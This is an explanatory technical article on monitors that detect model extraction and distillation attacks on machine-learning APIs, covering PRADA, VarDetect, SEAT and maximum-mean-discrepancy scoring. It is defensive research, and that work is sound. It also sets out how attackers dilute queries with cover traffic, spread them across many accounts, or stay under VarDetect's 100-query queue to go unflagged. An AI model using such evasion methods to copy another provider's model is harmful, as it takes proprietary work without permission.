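# Learned similarity and out-of-distribution detectors for model extraction queries

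## What do these detectors look at, and what do they compare?

Model extraction means querying a machine-learning model and training a copy on its answers. The risk falls on companies that sell access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a client's software send inputs and get outputs without access to the model's internal parameters. One family of detectors tries to catch extraction while it is happening. These detectors use a trained neural network to turn each query into a vector, store queries over time, and test whether the collection is distributed like benign traffic or whether its queries are suspiciously similar to each other.

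A company might sell access to a classifier of German traffic signs. A client uploads an image *x*, gets back *g(x)*, and saves the pair. The output *g(x)* is either a label, such as "yield", or a list of probabilities for all 43 kinds of sign that the classifier can recognise. A few thousand pairs make a training set, labelled by the company's classifier for the price of ordinary queries, and the client trains a new network on it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the original the target model and the copy the substitute model; other authors call the original the victim.

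*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes extraction as a loop. The attacker sends a first batch of images to the model and trains a rough substitute on the answers. The attacker then uses the substitute to construct new images that should be informative, sends those, and retrains on all the answers so far, repeating until the query budget runs out. The attacks tested in the paper took between 1,600 and 10,000 queries. A successful attacker gets free use of a near-equivalent model, or a private copy on which to rehearse adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to make the original model err.

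For language models, extraction is usually called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the model that produces the data (answers, reasoning, or judgments about which answers are better) the teacher, and the model that learns from it the student. Distillation is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It becomes extraction when a client distils someone else's model without permission.

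Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured how well one such copy performed. The victim model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attack method, MeaeQ, queried it with text derived from Wikipedia. A student model trained on the answers reached 76.38% accuracy on held-out review sentences and agreed with the victim on 78.33% of them. This is mediocre for a two-way choice, but the attacker didn't need a collection of film reviews.

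### What an attacker sends

Attackers on image classifiers have drawn their queries from three sources. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with traffic signs. The crudest source is synthetic noise, images whose pixels are random numbers. Other attackers start with a small stock of real signs and perturb them. In one attack that Juuti and colleagues re-ran, the attacker makes a copy of each image with its pixels shifted by a tenth of the brightness range, in the direction that most disturbs the current substitute model's answer, which doubles the number of images every round. Others take unrelated photographs from the public web, such as dogs, kitchens or ships, which the classifier must still assign to some class of traffic sign. Pal and colleagues regard these photographs as the most potent source.

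Later attackers have refined synthetic queries. Zhao and colleagues describe "data-free" attacks, which need no real images because a generator network produces images on which the target and the substitute disagree as much as possible.

In each of these cases, a person who saw the images would often notice something odd. Language-model extraction differs because the attacker can draw on the same kinds of text that honest clients send. The attacks that Liu and colleagues collected use sentences from Wikipedia, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and machine-generated questions about medicine. Anthropic describes a prompt from its own traffic that casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data. Thousands of honest customers could have written that prompt, and it became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands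 of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

Liu and colleagues also measured how ordinary such prompts look by applying two existing anomaly scores to single queries. They computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen extraction query gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one; 50% is chance. DATE, a network trained to recognise anomalous text, reached 49.5%. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of the benign data relative to their spread, reached 70.1%. The same kind of score had reached between 97.6% and 99.8% when its designers tested it on recognising requests that a dialogue system does not support. Extraction prompts are evidently much harder to tell apart from benign queries than off-topic requests are.

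### Query, account and traffic window

Detectors for extraction are usually stateful monitors, which remember past queries and judge them together. Even a plainly odd query proves little by itself. Pal and colleagues argue for ignoring it because honest users occasionally send strange inputs, and an alarm for every one would overwhelm the security team. A single query also does little harm, since it gives the attacker only one of the thousands of labelled examples needed for a usable substitute. The harm and most of the evidence come from many queries taken together.

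Many detectors group queries by account. VarDetect, a monitor built by Pal and colleagues, keeps a queue of each account's latest 100 queries and compares that queue with benign data. A verdict on an account is easy to act on, because the provider can inspect or suspend it. But an attacker can open more accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI observed 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users within two days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That is about four requests per user, far too few to fill a queue of 100.

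Liu and colleagues group by traffic window instead: a batch of recent queries on which the detector makes one decision, whether they come from one account, from several, or from the whole API over a short interval. If *P<sub>b</sub>* is the distribution of benign queries and *P<sub>a</sub>* that of the attacker's, they model a window under attack as a sample from the mixture

(1 − ρ) *P<sub>b</sub>* + ρ *P<sub>a</sub>*,

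where ρ is the attacker fraction. A single account that does nothing but extract has ρ = 1. An attacker who mixes in innocent cover queries lowers ρ, and so does a provider who pools the attacker's accounts with everyone else's.

Pooling queries across accounts makes it possible to detect an attack spread too thinly to be detected in any one account, but it also mixes the attack's queries with benign ones. In most of the experiments a window holds 1,500 queries, so when 5% of them are extraction queries (ρ = 0.05), the detector has to detect 75 among 1,425 benign ones. If it does, the operator knows that something in the window is wrong, but still has to find out which queries are responsible and who sent them.

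A larger window also makes statistical tests more reliable by giving them more data, but the provider keeps answering queries while the window fills. A 1,600-query attack, like those Juuti and colleagues tested, would be nearly over before a single account had filled a 1,500-query window.

### Distance from benign data, and resemblance within a client's queries

However the queries are grouped, the detector needs a measure of how similar two queries are. Comparing raw inputs works poorly because queries with similar content can have very different raw inputs. Shifting a photograph of a stop sign by a few pixels changes a large share of its pixel values, and "How do I lower a fever?" shares almost no words with "What brings down a high temperature?" Detectors therefore use an encoder, a neural network that converts each query into a list of tens or hundreds of numbers called an embedding.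 Training is meant to make the encoder give similar queries nearby embeddings, so that the distance between two embeddings can serve as a measure of how much the queries differ in content. What the encoder treats as similar depends on its training data and objective, and this training is the first point at which the defender's data enter the detector.

The defender can look for two signals in the embeddings. One is distance from benign data. To measure it, the defender assembles a benign reference set, a sample of what it considers legitimate use. Liu and colleagues use old queries, while VarDetect uses the protected model's own training images. The detector then compares the embeddings of incoming queries with those of the reference set. Queries are out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution than the reference data. For example, random static and holiday photographs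 are out-of-distribution for a traffic-sign classifier, so this signal works well for detecting them.

But honest clients can also send out-of-distribution queries. Juuti and colleagues include among their benign clients one who sends Belgian traffic signs to a classifier trained on German ones. Pal and colleagues also count as benign a user who sends types of sign that were missing from the training data. A detector that relies on distance has to accept this much novelty and flag anything beyond it, and the right threshold depends on how varied the reference set is.

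The other signal is similarity among the client's own queries. An attacker who repeatedly perturbs a few real signs produces families of near-copies. Each copy may pass for a real sign when compared with the reference set, but comparing the copies with each other reveals the attack. SEAT, another 2021 detector, trains an encoder to recognise pairs of near-copies. Legitimate clients can also send near-identical queries. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that photographs a sign 30 times while driving towards it, and these bursts of pictures caused many false alarms at one of the stricter settings of their detector. An attacker who sends thousands of unrelated photographs may show little similarity among queries.

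Comparing a client's queries only with each other reduces the defender's need for benign data but doesn't eliminate it. The defender still has to decide how much similarity is too much, and benign traffic is the natural reference for that decision.

PRADA, the detector from Juuti and colleagues, is the main predecessor of this family and needs no learned encoder. For each new image, it measures the raw-pixel distance to the nearest stored query from the same client with the same predicted class. Once it has more than 100 such distances, it tests whether they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, as benign clients' distances roughly do.

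### Error rates, and why small ones matter

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of attack windows, or attacking accounts, it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign ones it flags. Loosening the detector's threshold tends to raise both rates. Liu and colleagues tested this on five pairs of attack and benign data. When they loosened their threshold by one step, the true positive rate for windows with 5% extraction queries rose from 74.4% to 83.6%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 1.6%.

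If a provider has a million benign accounts and checks each of them once, a false positive rate of 1.6% produces 16,000 false alarms. The table gives the number of false alarms, and the share of all alarms that are genuine, for three false positive rates, assuming the detector catches every extracting account. Liu and colleagues report the 0.3% rate for benign windows in their main experiment. They also cite SEAT's original result, in which it flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts on 13 sets of image queries.

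| False positive rate | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms, if 100 accounts are extracting | Genuine share of alarms, if 10,000 accounts are extracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 3% | 77% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 17% | 95% |

With 100 extracting accounts and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the detector flags about 30 honest customers for every attacker. A provider that repeats the check daily gets another 3,000 false alarms each day. The last column shows how much the result depends on how common extraction is, which a provider seldom knows in advance. Extraction may be common at the largest companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation. Those companies also have very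 many honest accounts, so the proportion of extracting accounts may still be low.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Pal and colleagues have a security team investigate the account, which takes staff time. Juuti and colleagues consider blocking the client or quietly returning wrong answers, either of which would serve an honest customer badly.

A published false-alarm rate also depends on what is counted. Juuti and colleagues split each simulated benign client's 6,000 queries into 120 chunks of 50 and count the chunks that set off an alarm. At one threshold for the traffic-sign model, they report alarms in 0.6% of chunks. If alarms were independent, about half of all benign clients would set off at least one over 6,000 queries (1 − 0.994<sup>120</sup> ≈ 0.51). Real alarms probably cluster on clients with unusual data, so the true share of clients should be smaller,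 but it could still be far above 0.6%.

Small rates are also hard to measure. The 0.3% false alarm rate of Liu and colleagues comes from 50 benign windows for each of 14 pairs of attack and benign data, repeated with three random seeds. Roughly six of these 2,100 windows raised a false alarm, and many of the windows share queries because each set comes from the same limited pool. An experiment of this size can show that the rate is low, but it is too small to determine whether a provider with a million accounts should expect 1,000 false alarms or 6,000.

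A low false-positive rate may not carry over to other data. When Liu and colleagues applied SEAT's account-level rule to text queries, it flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers, hardly better than picking accounts at random.

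## How does maximum mean discrepancy compare a client's queries with benign ones?

A detector that looks for distance from benign data has to compare two sets of embeddings, one from the benign reference set and one from the traffic window. Comparing their averages is the simplest method, but it misses an attacker whose queries scatter evenly around the benign average. Estimating the density of queries across the embedding space would catch that attacker, but with several hundred dimensions it would take far more queries than a window holds.

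Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions using only the similarities between pairs of points. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built statistical tests on it and tried them on several kinds of data, including gene activity in normal and tumour tissue. Each gene activity measurement had 12,600 dimensions, yet with samples of only 25, their best tests missed the difference about 1% of the time. Pal and colleagues use MMD to score query traffic, as do Liu and colleagues.

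### Similarity within and between sets

A kernel is a function *k* that takes two embeddings and returns a similarity score. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the embeddings and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical embeddings score 1. With a bandwidth of 1, embeddings one unit apart score 0.61, two units apart 0.14 and three units apart 0.01.

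Let *P* be the distribution of benign embeddings and *Q* the distribution of the client's. The squared MMD combines three average similarities:

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

E is the average over random draws, *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from *P*, and *y* and *y*′ are independent draws from *Q*. The formula adds the average similarity between two benign queries to the average similarity between two client queries, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a benign query and a client query. If *P* and *Q* are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the client's queries lie away from the benign ones, the similarity between the two sets falls and MMD rises. MMD also rises if the client's queries cluster in the middle of the benign region, because they then resemble each other more than they resemble benign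 queries.

The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average over *P* and its average over *Q*, among all smooth functions up to a certain size. Gretton and colleagues call the function that attains this difference the witness function. Up to a constant factor, its value at a point is the point's mean similarity to one set minus its mean similarity to the other. After an alarm, an operator could compute the witness function for every query in the window to identify those that resemble the window much more than the reference set.

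The provider can't observe *P* and *Q* directly and has to estimate the averages from samples. Given *m* reference embeddings *X* = {*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>m</sub>} and *n* client embeddings *Y* = {*y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub>}, the unbiased estimate is

MMD²<sub>u</sub>(*X*, *Y*) = [1 / *m*(*m* − 1)] Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>) + [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *k*(*y*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>j</sub>) − [2 / *mn*] Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *k*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>j</sub>).

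Each Σ adds up the similarities of all the pairs indexed below it, and the bracket in front divides by the number of pairs. The condition *i* ≠ *j* excludes comparing an embedding with itself. "Unbiased" means that the estimates average out to the true squared MMD over many samples.

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, the bandwidth is 1, and the reference set is {0, 1}. A client sends two queries with embeddings 3 and 4. The two points in each set are one unit apart, so the similarity within each set is 0.6065. The four pairs between the sets are 3, 4, 2 and 3 units apart, and their mean similarity is 0.0395. The estimate is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.0395 ≈ 1.13.

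Another client's embeddings are 0.5 and 1.5. The similarity within each set is still 0.6065, but three of the four pairs between the sets are only half a unit apart, and the mean similarity between the sets is 0.7430. The estimate is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.7430 ≈ −0.27.

An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself can't. When *P* and *Q* are equal, the true value is zero, so the estimate must fall below zero on some samples to balance those where it is above zero. A negative score therefore gives no evidence that *P* and *Q* differ. The score in the example is negative because the two sets happen to interleave, so most points are closer to the other set's points than to their own partner.

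### When zero MMD implies equal distributions

With some kernels, two different distributions can have an MMD of zero. If *k*(*x*, *y*) is the product *xy*, the squared MMD reduces to the squared difference between the two means. Benign embeddings split evenly between 0 and 1 would then be indistinguishable from a client's embeddings that are all 0.5. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in variance, but still can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different shapes.

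The Gaussian kernel avoids this weakness because its MMD is zero if and only if the two distributions are equal. Kernels with this property are called "characteristic". For the client who sends only 0.5, the squared MMD at bandwidth 1 is about 0.04.

This guarantee applies to the embeddings, and an encoder can give very different queries the same embedding. If the embeddings of extraction queries and benign queries have the same distribution, their MMD is zero, however different the queries are.

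The guarantee also concerns the true distributions, and a detector has only samples, so a low MMD can never prove that a client is honest. Gretton and colleagues describe a case that defeats every test. Someone collects *m*² benign queries and then sends *m* of them, picked at random with repeats allowed. More than half the time no query repeats, and the batch is then statistically the same as *m* fresh benign queries. For a window of 1,500 queries, the collection would have to hold 2.25 million.

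### What the bandwidth does

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, but the bandwidth determines how large a difference appears relative to the sampling noise. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the estimate for {0, 1} against {3, 4} drops from 1.13 to practically zero because every point resembles only itself. With a bandwidth of 100, it drops to 0.0009 because all the points look nearly identical.

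*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, a 2016 review, offers another way to understand this.

As the review describes it, MMD compares two distributions frequency by frequency, and the kernel sets the weight of each frequency. A wide Gaussian kernel puts nearly all its weight on low frequencies, which capture broad differences in where the embeddings lie. A narrow one also gives weight to higher frequencies, which capture fine detail that is harder to tell from noise in a small sample.

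Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the two samples combined, which they call a heuristic compromise between very small and very large bandwidths. Liu and colleagues take the median over benign embeddings only. This keeps the kernel fixed from one window to the next, which a shared threshold requires. They average four Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths of half, one, two and four times that median, so that the result depends less on any single bandwidth.

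### Setting the threshold with benign traffic

The provider can set a threshold for suspicious scores without any examples of attacks, by comparing benign traffic with itself. It draws two batches from its pool of benign queries, computes the MMD between them, and repeats this many times. These scores measure how much benign batches differ by chance. The provider sets the threshold at a high percentile of them and flags any window whose score exceeds it. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 comparisons and the 95th percentile.

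A provider could instead use a threshold that is valid for any distribution. Gretton and colleagues derive one for the unbiased estimate. With a kernel that ranges from 0 to 1, two samples of 1,500 and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.18, which is very cautious. In an experiment on recordings of brain activity with 4,000 samples, a test with this kind of threshold never detected the difference between two conditions, while a test that estimated its threshold by reshuffling the data always did.

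Calibrating at the 95th percentile should produce false alarms on about 5% of benign windows, but only if the provider scores incoming windows the same way as the calibration batches. Liu and colleagues compute each calibration score from a single pair of batches, but they score an incoming window by its average MMD from 20 reference batches. Averaging cancels most of the noise from the reference side. If the batches were independent, benign windows' scores would vary only about half as much as the calibration scores, so far fewer than 5% would cross the threshold. The measurements fit this explanation, since the false positive rate was 5.3% with one reference batch per window and 0.3% with 20. A provider that uses the 95th-percentile rule without averaging should expect a rate closer to 5.3%.

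The calibration batches also need to have no queries in common, because shared queries lower the calibration scores and make the threshold too low. For example, comparing {0, 1} with an exact copy of itself gives an unbiased estimate of −0.39. Random batches from one pool differ only by chance, so the threshold doesn't account for an honest customer whose queries are unlike the pool's.

### The dilution law

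A window that mixes extraction queries with benign ones has a much lower MMD than a pure attack, and the size of the drop follows from the geometry of the kernel. Gretton and colleagues show that the kernel implicitly assigns each embedding *x* a vector φ(*x*), usually with infinitely many dimensions, such that *k*(*x*, *y*) is the inner product of φ(*x*) and φ(*y*). Averaging φ over a distribution gives a mean vector μ, and MMD is the distance between two such means:

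MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = ‖μ<sub>P</sub> − μ<sub>Q</sub>‖².

Let μ<sub>b</sub> be the mean vector of benign traffic and μ<sub>a</sub> that of the attacker's queries. A window with attacker fraction ρ has the mean (1 − ρ)μ<sub>b</sub> + ρμ<sub>a</sub>. Subtracting μ<sub>b</sub> leaves ρ(μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>), so

MMD²(window, benign) = ρ² × MMD²(attack, benign).

When half the queries in a window come from an attacker, the signal is a quarter of what it would be if all of them did. It falls to 1/100 of that full-attack level when the attacker's share is 10%, and to 1/400 when it is 5%.

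The noise in the estimate determines whether the detector can still pick out such a weak signal. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) gives the variance of the unbiased estimate as the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/*n* and a term that shrinks like 1/*n*², where *n* is the size of each sample. When both samples are benign, the 1/*n* term is zero, so the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shrinks like 1/*n*.

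The signal is proportional to ρ² and the noise to 1/*n*, so the provider must keep ρ²*n* constant to keep their ratio the same. If the attacker fraction halves, the window must be about four times as large, and the reference batches must grow to match. When an attack is present, the 1/*n* term in the variance returns, but for a diluted attack that term is roughly proportional to ρ², so the rule still holds.

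Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional, benign ones follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, attack ones follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, and the bandwidth is 1. A client that sends only attack queries then has a squared MMD of 0.90, and the standard deviation of a benign client's score is about 0.77/*n*. The table gives the window size at which the attack's squared MMD reaches three times that standard deviation.

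| Attacker fraction | Squared MMD | Window size needed | Extraction queries in that window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 260 | 26 |
| 5% | 0.0022 | 1,000 | 51 |
| 2.5% | 0.00056 | 4,100 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.00009 | 26,000 | 260 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000009 | 2,600,000 | 2,600 |

This attack is easy to detect because its queries lie three standard deviations from the benign average. Detecting attacks that lie closer takes larger windows at every attacker fraction. Liu and colleagues also found that larger windows greatly improved detection of diluted attacks on text models.

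The last column shows how many extraction queries get through before the window is large enough to detect them. This number grows like 1/ρ, so dilution helps the attacker. At an attacker fraction of 0.1%, a complete 1,600-query attack, the size of the smallest that Juuti and colleagues tested, would easily fit inside a single window. To dilute the attack this much, the attacker has to send more cover traffic or take longer.

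Large windows also require a lot of computation from the provider, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the window size. Comparing 1,500 queries with 1,500 reference queries takes about 4.5 million similarity scores, and comparing 26,000 with 26,000 takes about 1.4 billion. Gretton and colleagues offer an estimate that needs less computation because it uses each query only once. It also needs almost no memory, which would suit a continuous stream of traffic. But its noise shrinks only like 1/√*n* so, by the same reasoning as before, detection would require sixteen times as many queries if the attacker fraction were halved.

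With a large enough window of queries, MMD will also flag any lasting difference from the reference set, including harmless changes in what customers ask.

### The floor of the biased estimate

A simpler estimate of squared MMD includes the comparisons of each embedding with itself and divides by *m*² and *n*² instead of *m*(*m* − 1) and *n*(*n* − 1). It is never negative. For {0, 1} and {0.5, 1.5}, it gives 0.12, whereas the unbiased estimate gave −0.27.

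The cost is a positive average score even when the two distributions are identical. Take two samples of *N* queries each from the same distribution, and let *s* be the mean similarity between two different queries. Within each sample, a share 1/*N* of the comparisons match a query with itself and score *k*(*x*, *x*), while the rest average *s*. Between the samples, all comparisons average *s*. Adding the two within-sample means and subtracting twice the mean between samples leaves

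(2/*N*) × (*k*(*x*, *x*) − *s*).

For a Gaussian kernel, *k*(*x*, *x*) is 1, so if the mean similarity is 0.6, the floor is 0.04 for samples of 20, 0.008 for samples of 100 and 0.0005 for samples of 1,500. Some detectors report MMD without squaring it, and the square roots of these floors are about 0.2, 0.09 and 0.02. VarDetect, for instance, averages unsquared biased estimates over many subsamples of 20 queries, which makes the score vary less but doesn't remove the floor.

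The floor is harmless if the provider calibrates with the same estimator, sample size and kernel that it uses on live traffic, because it then raises calibration and live scores by the same amount. A threshold reused under different settings can be too low or too high. With a mean similarity of 0.6, an unsquared threshold of 0.1 would flag most benign comparisons of 20 queries, but it would be several times the typical benign score at 1,500 queries. The kernel also affects the scale. A detector that adds five kernels together produces squared scores five times as large as one that averages them. The unbiased estimate has no floor, but its noise still depends on the sample size and kernel, so its thresholds can't be reused under different settings either.

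## How does a detector built on a variational autoencoder work?

MMD can reveal a difference between a client's queries and benign ones only if the encoder preserves it. VarDetect, Pal and colleagues' monitor for image classifiers, uses the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. An ordinary VAE learns from benign images alone, but VarDetect's also learns from artificial outliers, and its training pushes the two groups far apart.

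### The ordinary loss

The encoder half of a VAE takes an image *x* and outputs a mean μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), each of them a list of 32 numbers in VarDetect. Together they describe a normal distribution in a 32-dimensional latent space. The network draws a random point *z* from this distribution, and the decoder half turns *z* into a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises

*L* = *L*<sub>latent</sub> + λ *L*<sub>recon</sub>.

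The reconstruction loss *L*<sub>recon</sub> is the average squared difference between *x* and *x̂*, and λ is its weight, which VarDetect sets to 0.5. The latent loss is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the image's distribution and a target distribution that the designer chooses. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal. If the target is a normal distribution with centre *c* and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, the divergence for one image is

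½ Σ<sub>j</sub> [(μ<sub>j</sub> − *c*<sub>j</sub>)² + σ<sub>j</sub>² − 1 − ln σ<sub>j</sub>²],

where *j* runs over the 32 dimensions. An ordinary VAE usually has its centre at 0. An image with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension then costs nothing, and one whose mean is off by 1 in every dimension costs 16.

Training on both losses places images near the centre of the latent space but keeps some distance between them. With only the latent loss, every image would get the same distribution, and the decoder would have no information to distinguish them. The reconstruction loss separates the images, but on its own it would let the encoder place them anywhere. The random draw also makes the decoder work from a slightly displaced point each time, so nearby points come to represent similar images.

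This loss does not constrain where the VAE maps images unlike its training data. Training a VAE only on traffic signs moves them all towards the centre, but a photograph of a dog may well land there too. The MMD between a window of dog photographs and the benign reference set could then be small.

### A second region for outliers

VarDetect adds a second target. For images from the protected model's training set, the centre is 0 in all 32 dimensions. For auxiliary outliers, it is 5 in all 32. Both targets have a standard deviation of 1. The new latent loss is the sum of two averages,

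*L*<sub>latent</sub> = E<sub>benign</sub>[KL to the target at 0] + E<sub>outlier</sub>[KL to the target at 5].

Placing an outlier at the benign centre adds ½ × 32 × 5² = 400 to the loss, so training strongly penalises the encoder for confusing the two groups. The two target distributions barely overlap, because their centres are 5√32 ≈ 28 units apart and a typical point drawn from either lies only about 6 units from its own centre.

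The encoder therefore learns one distinction, between benign inputs and outliers. It has to separate a stop sign from a yield sign only as much as is necessary for the decoder to reconstruct each image.

Pal and colleagues make one outlier from each training image. They draw an average brightness between 0 and 1, fill an image *n* with normal noise around that brightness with a standard deviation of 1, and blend it with the training image *x*:

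outlier = τ*x* + (1 − τ)*n*, with every pixel clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

The mixing weight τ sets how much of the original image remains. Since the noise has a standard deviation as large as the whole brightness range, an outlier with τ near 0 is mostly black and white speckle. With τ = 0.9, it is a recognisable sign with noise of about a tenth of the brightness range.

Pal and colleagues considered using adversarially perturbed images as outliers for VarDetect but decided against it. Attackers had already fooled networks trained to detect such images easily, and the team didn't want to tailor the detector to one kind of attack. An earlier detector was trained on the attacker's own dataset, which Pal and colleagues consider unrealistic. VarDetect needs only the training set and a random-number generator.

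Even so, the outliers resemble some attacks more than others. Those with a low τ look like the random-pixel images that the crudest attackers send, and those with a high τ have pixel changes roughly as small as those in perturbation attacks. No outlier looks like a clean photograph of a dog. Only experiments can show whether the encoder places such photographs with the outliers, because that depends on how it generalises.

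### From a query to an alarm

After training, the provider no longer needs the decoder or the random draw. It encodes all the training images once and keeps their means μ(*x*) as the benign reference set. Then it processes each account as follows.

1. The provider adds each new query to the account's queue.
2. Once the queue holds more than 100 queries, the provider drops the oldest one.
3. It draws 20 encodings at random from the reference set and 20 from the queue, and computes the MMD between them. It repeats this 100 times and averages the results.
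4. If the average exceeds a threshold δ, it raises an alarm.

The test runs again after every new query, so the queue works as a sliding window. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The wide ones are needed because a kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives nearly the same value for distances of 10 and 28.

With these settings, the score would be about 2.98 if every training image landed exactly on the benign centre and every query in the queue landed exactly on the outlier centre. A threshold of 0.5 is about a sixth of that score.

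The low scores of benign clients imply that the encoder packs nearly all benign images into a tiny part of the latent space. With subsamples of 20 and five summed kernels, the MMD score has a floor whose square is (2/20) × (5 − *s*), where *s* is the mean similarity between two benign encodings. In the experiments, clients who sent ordinary test images scored below 0.25, so *s* must be at least about 4.4 out of a possible 5, which means that two benign images typically lie within about 1.4 units of each other. The latent loss helps explain this, because it pulls the mean of each benign image to the centre and does nothing to spread the means out. The MMD score therefore mostly reflects how many of a client's queries land outside that region and how far away they are.

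An earlier version of the design, VarDefend, supports this reading. It comes from Gupta's (2020) master's thesis at the Indian Institute of Science, *Model Extraction Defense using Modified Variational Autoencoder*. Gupta later wrote the VarDetect paper with Soham Pal and both thesis supervisors. VarDefend had a stateful version that used MMD, and a per-query version that ran an ordinary outlier detector on each encoding and refused any query that looked out-of-distribution. On Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the per-query version refused more than 98% of attack queries and about 0.05% of benign ones. It did this without MMD, which suggests that the encoder accounts for most of the separation between attack and benign queries.

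Gupta proposed the per-query version for colluding attackers. The number of accounts they use doesn't matter, because the provider never has to collect an account's queries. An attacker who sent 10,000 queries would get fewer than 200 answers. VarDetect dropped this version, so an attacker who sends no more than 100 queries from each account is never tested.

### Which thresholds work

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on three classifiers. One sorts small grey pictures of clothing into ten classes (Fashion-MNIST), one recognises 43 types of German traffic sign (GTSR), and one reads digits from photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The attackers sent random noise, perturbed versions of real images, or photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of web images. One benign client sent images from the classifier's test set, and another sent images of classes the classifier had never seen.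 To simulate the second client, the researchers held out half of the classes and trained both the classifier and the VAE on the rest.

The table gives the highest threshold at which each client still set off an alarm, out of the six tested (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5).

| Client sends | Fashion-MNIST | GTSR | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Perturbed real images | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
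| Public photographs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign images of unseen classes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Benign test images | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a setting of 0.5, VarDetect flags all three attackers and neither benign client on each of the three datasets. At 1, it misses the attacker that uses public photographs on GTSR and SVHN. At 0.25, it flags the benign client with unseen classes on Fashion-MNIST and GTSR.

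Random noise is the easiest to detect and public photographs are the hardest, as expected from how the outliers are made. On Fashion-MNIST, the researchers also plotted the encodings. The encodings of all three attackers' queries, including the photographs, had moved away from the benign images towards the outliers, although the VAE had never trained on a photograph. So the encoder generalises, but on the two colour datasets the photographs still score much lower than noise.

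The right threshold is hard for a provider to find, because benign traffic shows only the lowest workable value and finding the highest requires attack traffic. The margin is narrow on GTSR, where the client with unseen signs scores somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5 and the attacker with photographs scores somewhere between 0.5 and 1. VarDetect does not include a procedure for choosing a threshold between the two scores.

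The client with unseen classes is a harsh test in one respect. A classifier can't correctly label a class it wasn't trained on, so few customers would send only such images, and a customer who mixed familiar and unfamiliar signs would score lower. The test is also lenient, because the held-out images come from the same dataset as the training images, with the same kind of camera and cropping. That may be why the digits did best. An unseen 7 shares its strokes, colours and background with the digits the VAE was trained on, while a sandal shares much less with a coat.

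The client with test images is an even easier case, because a test set is meant to be drawn from the same distribution as the training set. A real customer's images might differ more, for example if they photographed every sign from one lorry at night. Juuti and colleagues had designed PRADA to avoid this dependence on the training distribution by comparing a client's queries only with each other. The drawback was that, according to Gupta, PRADA could not block attacks that used public photographs.

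The results also don't include a false positive rate. They give one outcome, alarm or no alarm, for each kind of client at each threshold, so a provider can't use them to estimate what fraction of honest customers would be flagged.

### What a blocked attacker keeps

Pal and colleagues next blocked each attacker as soon as the score crossed the threshold and measured the accuracy of the substitute model the attacker could train on the answers received by then. The table compares this accuracy with the accuracy after 100,000 queries without blocking.

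| Attacker sends | Fashion-MNIST | GTSR | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 25.33% → 7.56% | 69.10% → 5.19% | 50.71% → 14.57% |
| Perturbed real images | 84.66% → 75.50% | 90.44% → 54.07% | 71.12% → 41.38% |
| Public photographs | 80.77% → 12.24% | 84.45% → 6.74% | 82.49% → 15.67% |

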